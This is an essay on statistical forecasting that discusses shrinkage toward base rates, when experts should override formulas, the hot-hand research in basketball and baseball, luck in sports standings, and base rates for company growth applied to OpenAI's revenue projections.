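In the right-hand column, the estimate falls as the observation rises, because a more extreme reading is more likely to be an error. The two versions produce exactly the same distribution of observations, so a forecaster with only one reading from each case cannot tell which version is true, no matter how many cases they collect.

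If 1% of cases are exceptional and 1% of readings are faulty, the estimate for an observation of 6 is 3.0, the same as under a plain normal prior. But the true level is very unlikely to be near 3. There is about a 48% chance that the case is exceptional and its level is near 5.8, and an equal chance that the reading is faulty and the level is near 0.2. A forecast that gives only the 3.0 leaves out these two possibilities, which matter for a decision.

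Errors like these are common even in careful fields. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) analyzed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other sciences. Repeated measurements of the same quantity differed by much more than their stated uncertainties allowed under a normal curve, and the differences often nearly followed a Cauchy curve. Extreme readings can also distort results without looking suspicious. *On Asymptotic Outlier Rejection in Bayesian Mixed Poisson Regression Models* (Pia and Vanhatalo, 2026) studied polar bears in the Kara Sea, where a single value from a corrupted satellite image changed the results considerably. The paper also proved that if an explanatory variable is infinitely far off, standard models for counts estimate its effect as zero, with complete certainty.

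Statisticians call this kind of clash a conflict between prior and data. *Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of work on it. When both the prior and the noise are normal, the estimate falls between them, often at a value that is implausible under either, like the 5 in the opening example. With heavy tails, the estimate typically moves toward one source and gives the other less and less weight as the conflict grows. In the simplest cases, the source with the heavier tail is the one that loses weight. Choosing tails therefore means deciding in advance which source to doubt when they disagree. O'Hagan and Pericchi add that the proofs cover only fairly simple models, much simpler than those statisticians use in practice.

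Gagnon (2023), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, presents a method that discards the prior when it conflicts with the data. He acknowledges that this relies on the strong assumption that the data can be trusted. He also found that heavy-tailed priors work when they have the wrong center but a reasonable spread, while many fail when the spread is far too small. A forecaster who is overconfident about a base rate may therefore need to widen the prior as well as give it heavy tails.

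A forecaster can test whether the data conflict with the prior before choosing between them. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) recommends checking the model of the data first, and the prior only if the data pass. The usual check on the prior calculates how often it would lead to a result at least as extreme as the one observed. *bayprior* (2026), a software package for building priors, reports this probability but warns against using it for a yes-or-no verdict, because such checks usually have too little statistical power. For example, under the normal prior fitted to the 18 players, a start as far from the average as Clemente's, in either direction, has a probability of about 7%. There is about a 70% chance that at least one of 18 players would have such a start, so a test of his 45 at-bats would not have singled him out.

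A second reading is better than any test on the first for telling an exceptional case from a faulty reading. In the example where exceptional cases and faulty readings each have a 1% share, a second reading of 6 raises the probability that the case is exceptional from 48% to over 99%. A second reading near 0 would be equally clear evidence that the first was faulty. This works only if the errors in the two readings are independent, which they would not be if the same leaked answers inflated two test scores.

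## How well do people judge when to override a statistical forecast?

Forecasters who use shrinkage formulas still have to decide when a case falls outside them. The standard example of a justified override is the broken-leg case from Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Even if a formula accurately predicts a man's visits to the cinema, anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should predict that he will stay at home.

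This override is legitimate because the fact is certain, the forecaster knows its effect, and the formula could not have included it. If any one of these conditions is missing, the case for overriding is weaker. Suppose the formula gives a 90% chance that the man will go. If the news of his broken leg comes from a neighbor who is right half the time, the chance falls only to about 45%, because the formula still applies if the neighbor is wrong. If he has a cold instead, the fact may be certain, but few people could say how often a cold keeps someone at home. And if the formula already includes illness, lowering its forecast would count the cold twice.

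Meehl's book also quotes the opposing view of the psychologist Gordon Allport, who saw every person as a unique case. Allport denied that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. His objection is fair when the forecaster knows something decisive about that delinquent, but otherwise 80% is still the best estimate.

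*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) lists a supply shortage, a planned promotion and a recent change in trend among the business equivalents of the broken leg. The change in trend is the weakest reason to override the formula, because the forecaster sees it in the same sales figures that the formula uses. People often mistake noise in such figures for patterns.

### Experiments on neglected base rates

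In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky found that people set base rates aside for evidence they themselves distrusted. They gave 114 psychology graduate students a sketch of Tom W., an orderly young man with little sympathy for others. A psychologist had supposedly written it from personality tests during Tom's last year of high school. The students ranked nine fields by how likely Tom was to be studying each in graduate school.

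More than 95% of the psychology students who read a personality sketch of Tom ranked computer science above humanities and education as his likely field of study, although a separate group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The rankings almost perfectly matched a third group's judgments of how similar Tom was to the typical student in each field (a correlation of .97), and they tended to run opposite to the base rates (−.65). An accurate and revealing sketch could have justified these rankings, but the psychology students expected predictions from the kind of personality test behind the sketch to be right only 23% of the time.

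In another experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told one group that people make correct predictions from such sketches in about 55% of cases, and told another group that the figure was 27%. The second group was less confident, giving its first choices a 56% chance of being right, compared with 70% in the first group. But its rankings were no closer to the base rates, whereas a shrinkage formula would have moved the predictions toward them.

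In the experiment with engineers and lawyers, participants' average estimate of the probability that the person described was an engineer was 50% when the pool had 30 engineers and 55% when it had 70. By Bayes' rule, a participant who answered 50% for the first pool should have answered 84% for the second. One sketch, of a well-liked man called Dick, contained nothing relevant to either profession, yet the median answer was 50% for both pools. Participants applied the base rate correctly when they had no sketch, but ignored it when they were given this irrelevant one.

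Kahneman and Tversky wrote that, under statistical theory, forecasters can ignore the base rate only when they expect to be infallible. A broken leg, unlike a personality sketch, comes close to that standard.

### Experts against formulas

The participants in these experiments had little at stake and no special knowledge of the people described. But professionals also do poorly against formulas. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behavior that compared expert judgment with a formula or statistical table. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The formulas also outperformed experienced experts, and experts did worse compared with the formulas when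 they had interviewed the person.

Expert judgment and formulas were about equally accurate in many of the studies Grove and colleagues reviewed, so their results are also consistent with experts knowing a good deal. The studies compared judgment alone with a formula alone, and an expert who sees the formula's forecast and departs from it only occasionally might do better than either.

Bail decisions in the United States give a more direct test, because judges see an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, accounts for the fact that nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if released. It finds that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.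 Some people can therefore recognize exceptions, but a person's willingness to override is poor evidence that they can.

### Adjusted forecasts in business

Companies that forecast demand for thousands of products usually start with a computer forecast, which planners then adjust for special circumstances. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) analyzed more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. On average, adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction.

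*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier analysis of the four companies, gives more detail. Three of the companies made drugs, food and household products, and their planners adjusted between 61% and 92% of forecasts. Planners at the fourth, a retailer, adjusted 14% of forecasts in one product group and 8% in another. In the table, an upward adjustment is in the right direction if actual sales were above the computer forecast, and a downward adjustment is if they were below it. An adjustment is large if it exceeds the median for adjustments in the same direction at the same company.

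| Adjustment | Small ones in the right direction | Large ones in the right direction | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, up | 55% | 74% | 29% | 40% |
| Manufacturers, down | 63% | 79% | 47% | 27% |
| Retailer, up | 36% | 61% | 32% | 65% |
| Retailer, down | 77% | 82% | 41% | 29% |

Fildes and colleagues attribute the difference between large and small adjustments to the quality of the information, since planners make a big change only when they trust what they have heard. The difference between upward and downward adjustments seems to reflect optimism. When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, the computer forecast had a median error of zero, so there was usually nothing to correct. Percentage errors exaggerate the contrast, because a forecast can be too high by any percentage but too low by at most 100%. But downward adjustments were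 also more often in the right direction, a comparison that does not depend on percentage errors.

Some of the bias arose because the retailer's planners often confused forecasting demand with deciding how much to stock, and because one manufacturer preferred to forecast too high. Bad timing does not fully explain the adjustments in the wrong direction, because at the manufacturers 33% of the adjustments made in the period after such an error were also wrong, and the figure was 43% for upward ones. None of the companies reviewed why planners had misjudged the direction, and planners treated each promotion as a unique event instead of looking up the effects of earlier ones.

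Fildes and colleagues also tested simple remedies on held-back data. One was to halve every adjustment, which amounts to shrinkage toward the computer forecast with a B of .5. For the retailer, this cut the average error of forecasts adjusted upward from 48% to 39%, though ignoring the adjustments would have cut it to 30%. For forecasts adjusted downward, halving raised the average error from 24% to 28%. Another remedy, canceling the smaller half of all adjustments, raised the average error in three of the four groups in the table and barely changed it in the fourth. Small adjustments are often mistaken, but most of the harm from upward adjustments came from a few very large errors.

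The most recent large study, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), is less favorable to planners. It combined about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Downward adjustments usually helped, particularly large ones, but upward ones were again more likely to reduce accuracy. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Instead, planners appeared to respond to cues that were irrelevant or had little diagnostic value.

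In laboratory experiments reviewed in the 2006 paper, people adjusted forecasts even when they had no extra information, and kept doing so when a screen showed that it was costing them money. They did better when they had reliable information about a real event that the formula had left out and noise did not hide the event's effect. These are nearly the same conditions as in the broken-leg case. People can also learn which sources to trust. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* describes a 1998 experiment in which business students made good use of correct rumors about future movements and quickly spotted false ones.

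People may also override an algorithm because it made errors, even when they have no new information about the next case. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports on two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 field observations from a multinational retailer. After a poor forecast, managers made larger adjustments if an AI system had produced it than if a traditional model had.

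An override can still be worth making for reasons other than accuracy. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* describes a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where letting merchants override the forecasts behind an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average. The study also found that more accurate forecasts do not necessarily raise profits, so the gain does not show that the merchants' forecasts were more accurate.

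### Longer forecasts and tournaments

The forecasts in the 2006 study looked only one period ahead, a month for the manufacturers and a week for the retailer. Technology forecasts often cover years, over which optimistic bias can grow larger. *Judgmental adjustments*, a section of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, describes a committee of government and industry experts who adjusted statistical forecasts of Australian tourism. A 2008 analysis concluded that the published forecasts were too optimistic, especially for the long run, and data up to 2011 showed the same bias. The textbook advises adjusting only for important information that the model lacks, and requiring forecasters to document and justify each change.

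Forecasting tournaments cover political and economic questions, which are closer to technology forecasting than weekly sales are. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, had a language model score 55,463 written explanations from a geopolitical tournament held from 2011 to 2015. Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of the explanations and statistical reasoning in 19%. Forecasters whose explanations relied on the inside view tended to be less accurate. But those who described adjusting an estimate upward tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of .15, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Perhaps this is because people who describe adjusting an estimate must have had a starting point. The correlation is modest, but it is evidence against a blanket rule that people should never adjust upward.

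### When a base rate deserves less weight

The case against overriding depends on having a good base rate, and researchers have disputed how often people have one. In *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, Koehler (1996) argued that psychologists had overstated the idea that people ignore base rates. As Koehler read the research, people almost always give base rates some weight, and more when the rates are reliable or come from experience. The engineer and lawyer experiment is consistent with this, since the difference between 50% and 55% was small but statistically significant. Koehler also objected to researchers who apply Bayes' rule mechanically, without checking its assumptions or asking what the decision maker is trying to achieve.

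Koehler's criticism is strongest when the base rate is ambiguous or unstable, as it was for US inflation before the pandemic. Beck admits sticking too closely to base rates during the pandemic and missing both the size and duration of the inflation surge. *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996), a reply to Koehler, points out that a base rate can permit a forecaster to assign a matching probability without requiring it. A forecaster whose reference classes give different base rates may therefore do better to give a range than a single number.

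The criticism also holds when the evidence about a case already includes the information the base rate would add. By 1970, Clemente's ten stable seasons were such strong evidence of his ability that the league average added almost nothing.

This defense holds less well for Tom W., because the students themselves expected the sketch to be a poor guide. It also doesn't excuse planners who override forecasts for products with long, stable sales records. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996), another reply to Koehler, accepts much of his critique but defends both laboratory experiments and Bayes' rule as a standard. That position seems right for forecasting, where the goal is accuracy and forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes.

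### Is "this technology is different" a broken leg?

Someone who says a technology is different wants to override the record of earlier technologies. The table compares the broken leg with three other possible reasons for an override.

| Reason for the override | Is it certain? | Is its effect known? | Is it missing from past cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man has broken his leg | Yes | Yes | Yes |
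| A pandemic has disrupted the economy | Yes | Only roughly | Almost entirely |
| OpenAI's revenue has tripled in a year | Yes | No | Partly |
| AI will speed up its own development | Partly | No | Largely |

OpenAI has grown fast, but that is weak evidence of how long the growth will last. Many past companies also grew fast, though Epoch AI found none that grew as fast at OpenAI's size. A forecaster can count that as evidence in the usual way, but the precedents are still relevant.

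The claim that AI will speed up its own development is a better candidate, because earlier technologies offer only weak parallels, such as the use of computers to design chips. AI systems already help with research, but it is much harder to estimate how much they will speed up progress, or whether shortages of chips, data or time for experiments will offset the gain. A forecaster who accepts the claim still has to estimate the size of the effect, which is trivial in the case of a broken leg.

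When a reason only partly meets the conditions, the forecaster should override the base rate only partly, as with the unreliable neighbor. For example, a forecaster could give a 22% chance to the $350 billion in 2028 revenue implied by OpenAI's growth rate and a 78% chance to the $29 billion implied by the precedents. The weighted average would equal the company's own projection. Stating the 22% gives critics a more specific claim to dispute than "this technology is different."

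Most claims that a technology is exceptional are also upward adjustments, the kind planners got wrong most often. The comparison is imperfect, because planners had incentives that technology forecasters may not share, and tournament forecasters have more often expected too little progress on AI than too much. But forecasters can at least keep a record of earlier claims that a technology was different and how each one turned out. The four companies in the 2006 study kept no comparable record.

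## What does sport show about hot streaks and lasting dominance?

Sport is a good place to study exceptional runs because players repeat much the same task thousands of times and someone records every result. Researchers have used these records to ask whether a streak makes the next success more likely, and how long the best teams stay ahead.

### The hot hand

Most basketball players, coaches and fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely than usual to make the next one. In 1985 the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this idea using shots from 48 home games of the Philadelphia 76ers, free throws by the Boston Celtics, and an experiment with 26 players from Cornell University's teams. In the experiment, most players took 100 shots from a distance at which they would make about half, moving to a new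 position after each shot.

The psychologists compared how often each player scored after at least three hits in a row and after at least three misses in a row. The averages were 49% and 45%, a gap luck could easily produce. They also found no sign of a hot hand in the games. They called the belief "a powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion", and argued that it persists because random sequences look streaky to people. If they were right, a forecaster should ignore a player's last few shots and use the long-run average.

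### A bias in counting what follows a streak

The conclusion stood for about thirty years, until Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) proved in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy* that the comparison was biased against finding a hot hand. Their simplest example uses three flips of a fair coin. For each possible sequence, they calculate the share of heads among the flips that immediately follow a head.

| Sequence | Flips straight after a head | Heads among them | Share of heads |
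|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | – | – |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The share can be calculated for six of the eight sequences, and its average over those six is 5/12, or about 42%, even though the coin is fair and four of the eight flips that follow a head are heads. The average is below 50% because each sequence counts equally, however many flips it contributes. HHH has two flips that follow a head, both heads, but it has the same weight as THT, where the only flip that follows a head is a tail.

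The bias shrinks as sequences get longer but grows with the length of the streak. In 100 flips, the expected share of heads is 49.5% after one head but only 35% after five in a row. Comparing the hit rate after a streak of hits with the rate after a streak of misses more than doubles the bias, because the rate after misses is too high for the same reason that the rate after hits is too low. A shooter with no hot hand who makes exactly half of 100 shots should on average appear to do 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses.

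The Cornell players did about 4 percentage points better. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's figure separately, the average gap rose from 3 points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7. The starting figure is 3 rather than 4 because of rounding and because one player never took a shot after three hits. Of the other 25 players, 19 shot better after hits. A test that shuffles each player's own hits and misses, which builds the bias into the comparison, gave the same result. For scale, the best three-point shooter in the National Basketball Association (NBA) shot 12 points better than the median one in the 2015–16 season.

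The results of other experiments changed in the same direction. In a repeat of the Cornell study with Olympic players, who took only 40 shots each, the gap went from −2 points to about +18. The revised gap was 8 points in the NBA's annual three-point contest, and 7 and 4 points in two studies with few shooters but many shots.

The Cornell data are much less informative about individual players. The standard error of 4.7 points for the average of 25 players implies a standard error of about 24 points for a typical player, roughly equal to the standard deviation of the corrected gaps. Luck alone could therefore account for nearly all the differences between players. By the shrinkage rule, the best estimate for each player is close to the group's 13 points, even for the one whose own gap was 56.

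Forecasters can make the same counting mistake with companies. Suppose good and bad years were coin flips. Someone who took many ten-year records, calculated how often a good year followed a good one in each, and averaged the results would get about 45% and might conclude that success tends to reverse. Pooling all the years avoids that error but can make success seem to cause more success. If one shooter makes 70% of shots and another makes 30%, and neither ever gets hot, 58% of the pooled shots that follow a hit are also hits, because a hit is more likely to have come from the better shooter. Much of the persistence that forecasters see in real data likewise comes from lasting differences in ability rather than momentum, though it is still useful for prediction.

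### Streaks in real games

Shots in a game come from different places, against different defenders, sometimes many minutes apart. Lantis and Nesson (2019), in *Hot Shots*, studied about 516,000 free throws and 2.07 million field goal attempts (shots in open play) from twelve NBA seasons. After making a free throw, a player was about 2 percentage points more likely to make the next, and 4.5 points more likely after making four in a row. Once they adjusted for the difficulty of each shot, one made field goal did not change the chance of making the next, and three in a row lowered it by 0.6 points.

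Pelechrinis and Winston (2022), in *The hot hand in the wild*, looked for individual exceptions. They trained a neural network to estimate the chance of making each shot from its distance, the nearest defender and other details, then checked whether players beat those estimates after a run of hits. Depending on the length of the run, 24 to 41 of the 153 players beat their estimates, by an average of 1.5 to 5.8 percentage points. Across all 153 players, the average was 1.4 to 2.7 percentage points worse than expected.

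Pelechrinis and Winston probably count too many players as streaky. They report that Kemba Walker's shooting percentage rose by 2.5 points after one made shot, with a p-value below .001. But that figure rests on 333 shots, for which luck alone has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. Their test seems to ignore the luck in a player's actual shooting percentage. They acknowledge that the average gain after four hits in a row may be inflated, because they had only about 33 such shots per player.

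Researchers disagree about why the hot hand fades in games. Brett Green and Jeffrey Zwiebel, in *The Hot-Hand Fallacy*, argue that opponents cancel it out by sending better or more defenders to a player who is doing well. Lantis and Nesson found that after a made field goal, the opposing team was more likely to substitute or call a time-out, and the shooter tended to take the next shot sooner and from further away. They still found no hot hand in two seasons with data on how close the defender was, though no controls capture everything a defense does.

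The other explanation is that a hot hand requires repeating nearly the same movement. Lantis and Nesson (2024), in *The Hot Hand in the NBA 3-Point Contest*, found a hot hand in the contests from 1986 to 2019 only while players kept shooting from the same spot. Once a player moved, even three hits in a row did not improve his chance of making the next shot, although nobody was defending. This is hard to reconcile with the Cornell experiment, in which players moved after every shot and the corrected gap was still 13 points. One of the two results may be partly due to chance.

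Baseball is a better test of Green and Zwiebel's explanation, because a team can do little to redirect its defense against one hitter. Andrews (2014), in *Why the "Hot Hand" May Be Real After All*, describes their analysis of two million at-bats over 12 years. A player's last 25 at-bats helped predict the next one. Hot hitters were expected to reach base 2.5 to 3 percentage points more often than if they had been cold, and were 30% more likely to hit a home run. Teams responded to hot hitters by about the right amount, except that they overreacted to the last five attempts.

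A later analysis found a smaller effect and shows how easily the counting goes wrong. In FanGraphs' *The Enigma*, Ben Clemens took 20-game stretches from the 2021 to 2024 seasons and called a hitter hot if he was well above his average for the season. Hot hitters then seemed only half as likely as others to be hot over the next 20 games, at 8.9% against 18.2%. This was misleading because the season average included the games Clemens was trying to predict. A hitter who stayed hot for 40 games raised his own average, which made him less likely to count as hot. When Clemens compared hitters with their previous year instead, a hot stretch raised the chance of another from 21.7% to 24.8%. The gain in batting value was about .003, compared with the .050 difference he required to call a player hot. Some of that gain may come from players whose skill had improved since the year before.

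The original claim that streaks carry no information was therefore wrong, at least for repeated shots under controlled conditions. But a streak usually justifies only a small adjustment to a player's long-run average, and opponents may cancel out even that small effect.

### How much luck each sport contains

Differences in ability between teams are much larger than any hot hand, but the final standings show them more clearly in some sports than in others. Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How often does the best team win*, estimated the strength of every team in four North American leagues from betting odds on about 55,000 games, after checking that the odds matched how often teams won. They then simulated neutral-site games between randomly chosen teams and recorded the better team's chance of winning.

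Their estimates also let a forecaster calculate how far to pull a team's winning percentage toward the average of 50%. The table applies the basic shrinkage rule, treating the spread of team strengths as true variation and the randomness of single games as luck. B is the share of a team's gap from 50% that the forecaster should keep.

| League | Median chance that the better team wins | Games in a season | B after 16 games | B after a full season |
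|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball (MLB) | 56% | 162 | .12 | .57 |
| Ice hockey (NHL) | 57% | 82 | .19 | .55 |
| American football (NFL) | 64% | 16 | .54 | .54 |
| Basketball (NBA) | 67% | 82 | .61 | .89 |

For a team that has won 12 of its first 16 games, a 75% record, the rule gives an estimate of 53% in baseball and 65% in basketball. The calculation is rough because it assumes that a team's strength stays constant through the season and that its opponents are average overall.

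Over a full season, luck affects the standings almost equally in three of the leagues. Baseball games are closer to coin flips than football games are, but baseball teams play ten times as many. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) reached a similar result with a different method, a model in which the weaker team wins a fixed share of games, from 37% in football and basketball to 44% in baseball. The strongest team finished with the best record 31% of the time in baseball, 30% in football, 32% in hockey and 45% in basketball. So even after a full season, the team with the best record is probably not the strongest.

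Winners fall back partly because they were lucky and partly because their real advantage shrinks. Lopez and colleagues estimated that between seasons, teams lose on average 31% of that advantage in football, 38% in baseball and basketball, and 46% in hockey. One cause is the draft, which usually gives the weakest teams the first choice of new players. At 38% a year, a team would keep about 9% of its advantage after five years, even if it lost nothing during the seasons. A longer season gives a better estimate of how good a team is now, but not of how fast its advantage will shrink.

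The 2007 New England Patriots, the most dominant team in the data, won all 16 regular-season games but lost the championship game. Lopez and colleagues estimated that the Patriots at their peak had an 87% chance of beating an average team. A team that stayed that strong all season and played only average opponents would win all 16 games only about one time in nine, so the Patriots' perfect regular season took luck as well as exceptional strength.

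### Careers far outside the distribution

Don Bradman, who batted for Australia from 1928 to 1948, is the standard example of an athlete who stayed far ahead of everyone else for a whole career. In Test cricket, the highest level of the international game, he averaged 99.94 runs per dismissal over 80 innings. No one else with as many innings has finished with an average above 61. The statistician Charles Davis calculated that Bradman's average was 4.4 standard deviations above the mean for Test batsmen, compared with 3.7 for Pelé's scoring rate in football and 3.4 for Michael Jordan's in basketball. Under a normal curve, about one person in 185,000 would be at least 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, and only a few thousand men have ever played Test cricket.

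A single innings depends heavily on luck, since one mistake ends it. The standard deviation of a batsman's scores is about equal to his average, so luck gives Bradman's average over 70 dismissals a standard deviation of about 12 runs. But a batsman with a true average of 61 would reach 99.94 over that many dismissals in fewer than one in 10,000 careers. As a second check, Bradman averaged 93.6 over 225 dismissals in his other first-class matches, often against weaker bowling.

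Adam Voges, another Australian, started almost as well. After 14 dismissals in Tests, Bradman was averaging 103 and Voges 95.5. Bradman averaged 99 for the rest of his career, while Voges averaged 15 and played his last Test within a year.

The likelihood ratio shows how little anyone could have known after 14 dismissals. Suppose a batsman's true average is either 100 or 50, and his chance of getting out stays the same however many runs he has. The ratio in favor of 100 is then approximately:

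likelihood ratio = (1/2)^(dismissals) × e^(runs ÷ 100)

Each dismissal halves the ratio, and each run raises it by about 1%. The table uses a prior of one in 1,000 that a leading batsman is of the rarer kind.

| Record | Dismissals | Runs | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the true average is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voges, early career | 14 | 1,337 | 39 | 4% |
| Bradman, early career | 14 | 1,442 | 112 | 10% |
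| Bradman, full career | 70 | 6,996 | 2 billion | Almost 100% |

It was right to doubt both early records, even though the doubt would have been mistaken about Bradman. A forecaster who looked beyond the Test scores could have done better. Voges was 35 when he played his first Test and had averaged in the 40s over a long first-class career. He had also scored 542 of his early runs against the West Indies, then one of the weaker teams, and they got him out only once. Bradman was 21 for most of his great 1930 series in England and had already made 452 not out, then the highest score in first-class cricket.

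A record-breaking season can also be a poor guide to a player's later performance. Roger Maris of the New York Yankees hit 39 home runs in 1960 and 61 in 1961, breaking Babe Ruth's single-season record and setting one that lasted 37 years. He hit 33 the next year and never more than 26 after that. A player whose true level was 40 would reach 61 by luck about once in 900 seasons, so luck was probably not the only cause. The 1961 season was eight games longer than before, and the league had just added two teams, which brought in weaker pitchers. Neither change explains why Maris then fell below his 1960 level, and injuries later held him back.

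Together, these cases suggest judging an exceptional record by how many separate chances the person or team had to fail and how much luck each involved. Sixteen baseball games are very weak evidence, a full basketball season is strong evidence, and 70 dismissals over twenty years can outweigh almost any prior. But a record built against one weak opponent or in one unusual season is much closer to a single observation than its length implies.

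### Where the comparison with sport breaks down

Athletes age on a fairly predictable schedule, so a forecaster can tell roughly when an athlete's dominance will end. Companies and technologies have no such schedule, because a company can replace its staff and products, and a technology can improve for decades as different people work on it. Athletes' careers may therefore make lasting dominance look rarer than it is elsewhere.

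Sport also has fixed rules, which keep luck and the spread of ability steady enough to measure from past seasons, though officials can change the rules when a player's dominance threatens the contest. In 1932–33 England's bowlers tried to contain Bradman by aiming fast, short balls at batsmen's bodies, with fielders placed to catch deflections. He averaged 56.6, his lowest in any series. The tactic was so unpopular that cricket's authorities later outlawed it. A dominant company can't expect regulators to ban the tactics that work against it, and regulators may even work against it themselves, much as the draft works against strong teams.

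The most serious problem is that people choose champions after the fact. In 2020 the basketball player Stephen Curry made 105 three-point shots in a row in a practice session, and the video spread widely. Pelechrinis and Winston recount that people calculated Curry would need to make more than 99% of such shots to have an even chance of doing this. That is true of 105 shots chosen in advance, but a player who makes 95% of practice shots would produce a run of 105 about once in every 4,400 shots, and Curry practices constantly. A player who makes 90% would need about 640,000 shots. Without knowing how many shots went unfilmed, nobody can tell how remarkable the run was.

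Bradman's record survives this objection because choosing the best of a few thousand players cannot account for a likelihood ratio of two billion, but shorter records often do not survive it. A list of companies or technologies that stayed dominant for decades leaves out the ones that looked just as strong early on and then faded, as Voges did. To estimate how often an early lead lasts, a forecaster has to include every company or technology that had one.

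## Can a company outgrow every precedent?

Companies publish accounts in good years and bad, so their records include early leaders that faded as well as those that lasted. Researchers have used these records to measure whether fast growth persists, and most of their findings support forecasters who expect it to slow.

### How long good results last

Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, followed US companies over several decades and counted how many beat the median growth rate several years in a row. If growth were a coin flip, one company in 32 would do so five years running. For profits, the share was close to that, so a run of fast profit growth barely predicted the next year's growth. Sales growth persisted somewhat more. Profit is often small relative to sales and costs, so a modest change in either can end a streak of profit growth while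 barely affecting sales growth. Chan and colleagues also found that stock analysts' long-term growth forecasts were too optimistic and had little predictive power.

Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How Long Must a Firm Be Great to Rule Out Chance?*, studied the level of performance instead of its growth. They measured how often US companies moved between performance ranks from year to year, then simulated companies that all faced the same odds of moving. Real companies stayed at the top for long periods more often than the simulated ones, so some have a lasting advantage. But a company needs a long record before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

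Suppose a company in the top fifth has a 60% chance of staying there next year, every other company has a 10% chance of getting in, and no company has a lasting advantage over the rest. About one company in 500 would then spend a given ten years entirely in the top fifth. If ranks were redrawn at random each year, the figure would be about one in ten million. A forecaster who assumes that a company's results in one year are independent of its results the year before will therefore see skill in many companies that have none.

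People who study only winners make a related error. Suppose 1,000 companies stake everything on one product and 50 become giants, while another 1,000 spread their bets and 5 become giants. Someone who studies only the 55 giants will find that 91% staked everything on one product and may recommend doing the same, although 95% of the companies that did so never became giants. Mauboussin and Callahan avoid this error in their base rates for sales growth because they choose companies by starting size. Their data probably still omit companies that went bankrupt or were acquired within five years, since those companies have no final sales figure.

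### OpenAI's forecast against 18,897 records

In the fall of 2025, OpenAI projected revenue of $145 billion for 2029. Its revenue in 2024 was $3.7 billion, so the projection required growth of 108% a year for five years. In Mauboussin and Callahan's 18,897 five-year records of companies that started at a similar size, growth averaged 7.0% a year, with a standard deviation of 10.6%. The projected growth rate is about 9.5 standard deviations above that average. If growth rates were normally distributed, the chance of a result at least that extreme would be about one in a billion trillion.

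That number is not a reliable probability, partly because it depends heavily on the scale used to measure growth. On a logarithmic scale, which suits a quantity that multiplies from year to year, the same forecast is only about 6.7 standard deviations from the mean, and the chance rises to roughly one in 100 billion. The normal curve also fits poorly where it can be checked against data, since growth of 55% to 60% a year is hundreds of times more common than it predicts. Mauboussin and Callahan describe the real distribution as more peaked in the middle, with fewer medium-sized changes and fatter tails.

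Growth rates have fat tails partly because the sample covers all industries, and a mixture of steady and volatile companies produces more extreme values than a single normal curve with the same overall spread. Company size adds to this mixture because large companies vary less. Among companies that started with $8 billion to $12 billion in sales, the average growth rate was 5.7% and the standard deviation was 9.6%. A five-year growth rate would be close to normally distributed if it were the sum of many small, independent influences, but for the fastest growers a single product or shortage often drives all five years, so good years don't average out with bad ones.

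### The probability of something that has never happened

No company in the sample grew by 108% a year. Instead of a base rate of zero, Mauboussin and Callahan mention two estimates, 3/N and 1/(N + 2), where N is the sample size. Both put OpenAI's chance of growing that fast below 0.1%.

If an event has never occurred in N independent cases, the rule 3/N gives an upper limit on its probability p. The chance of never seeing the event is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, so any higher probability would make the empty record surprising. Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate of p, 1/(N + 2), by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After k successes in n cases, the estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is correct for a forecaster who initially considered every value of p equally likely.

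Both rules depend on N, and 18,897 is too large a value for it. The records come from only 2,229 companies, about 8.5 each, and consecutive records for one company share four of their five years. A company that grew slowly in the 1980s might appear eight times, but those records aren't eight independent failures to grow fast.

| What counts as a case | N | Upper limit, 3/N | Estimate, 1/(N + 2) |
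|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year records | 18,897 | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 18,900 |
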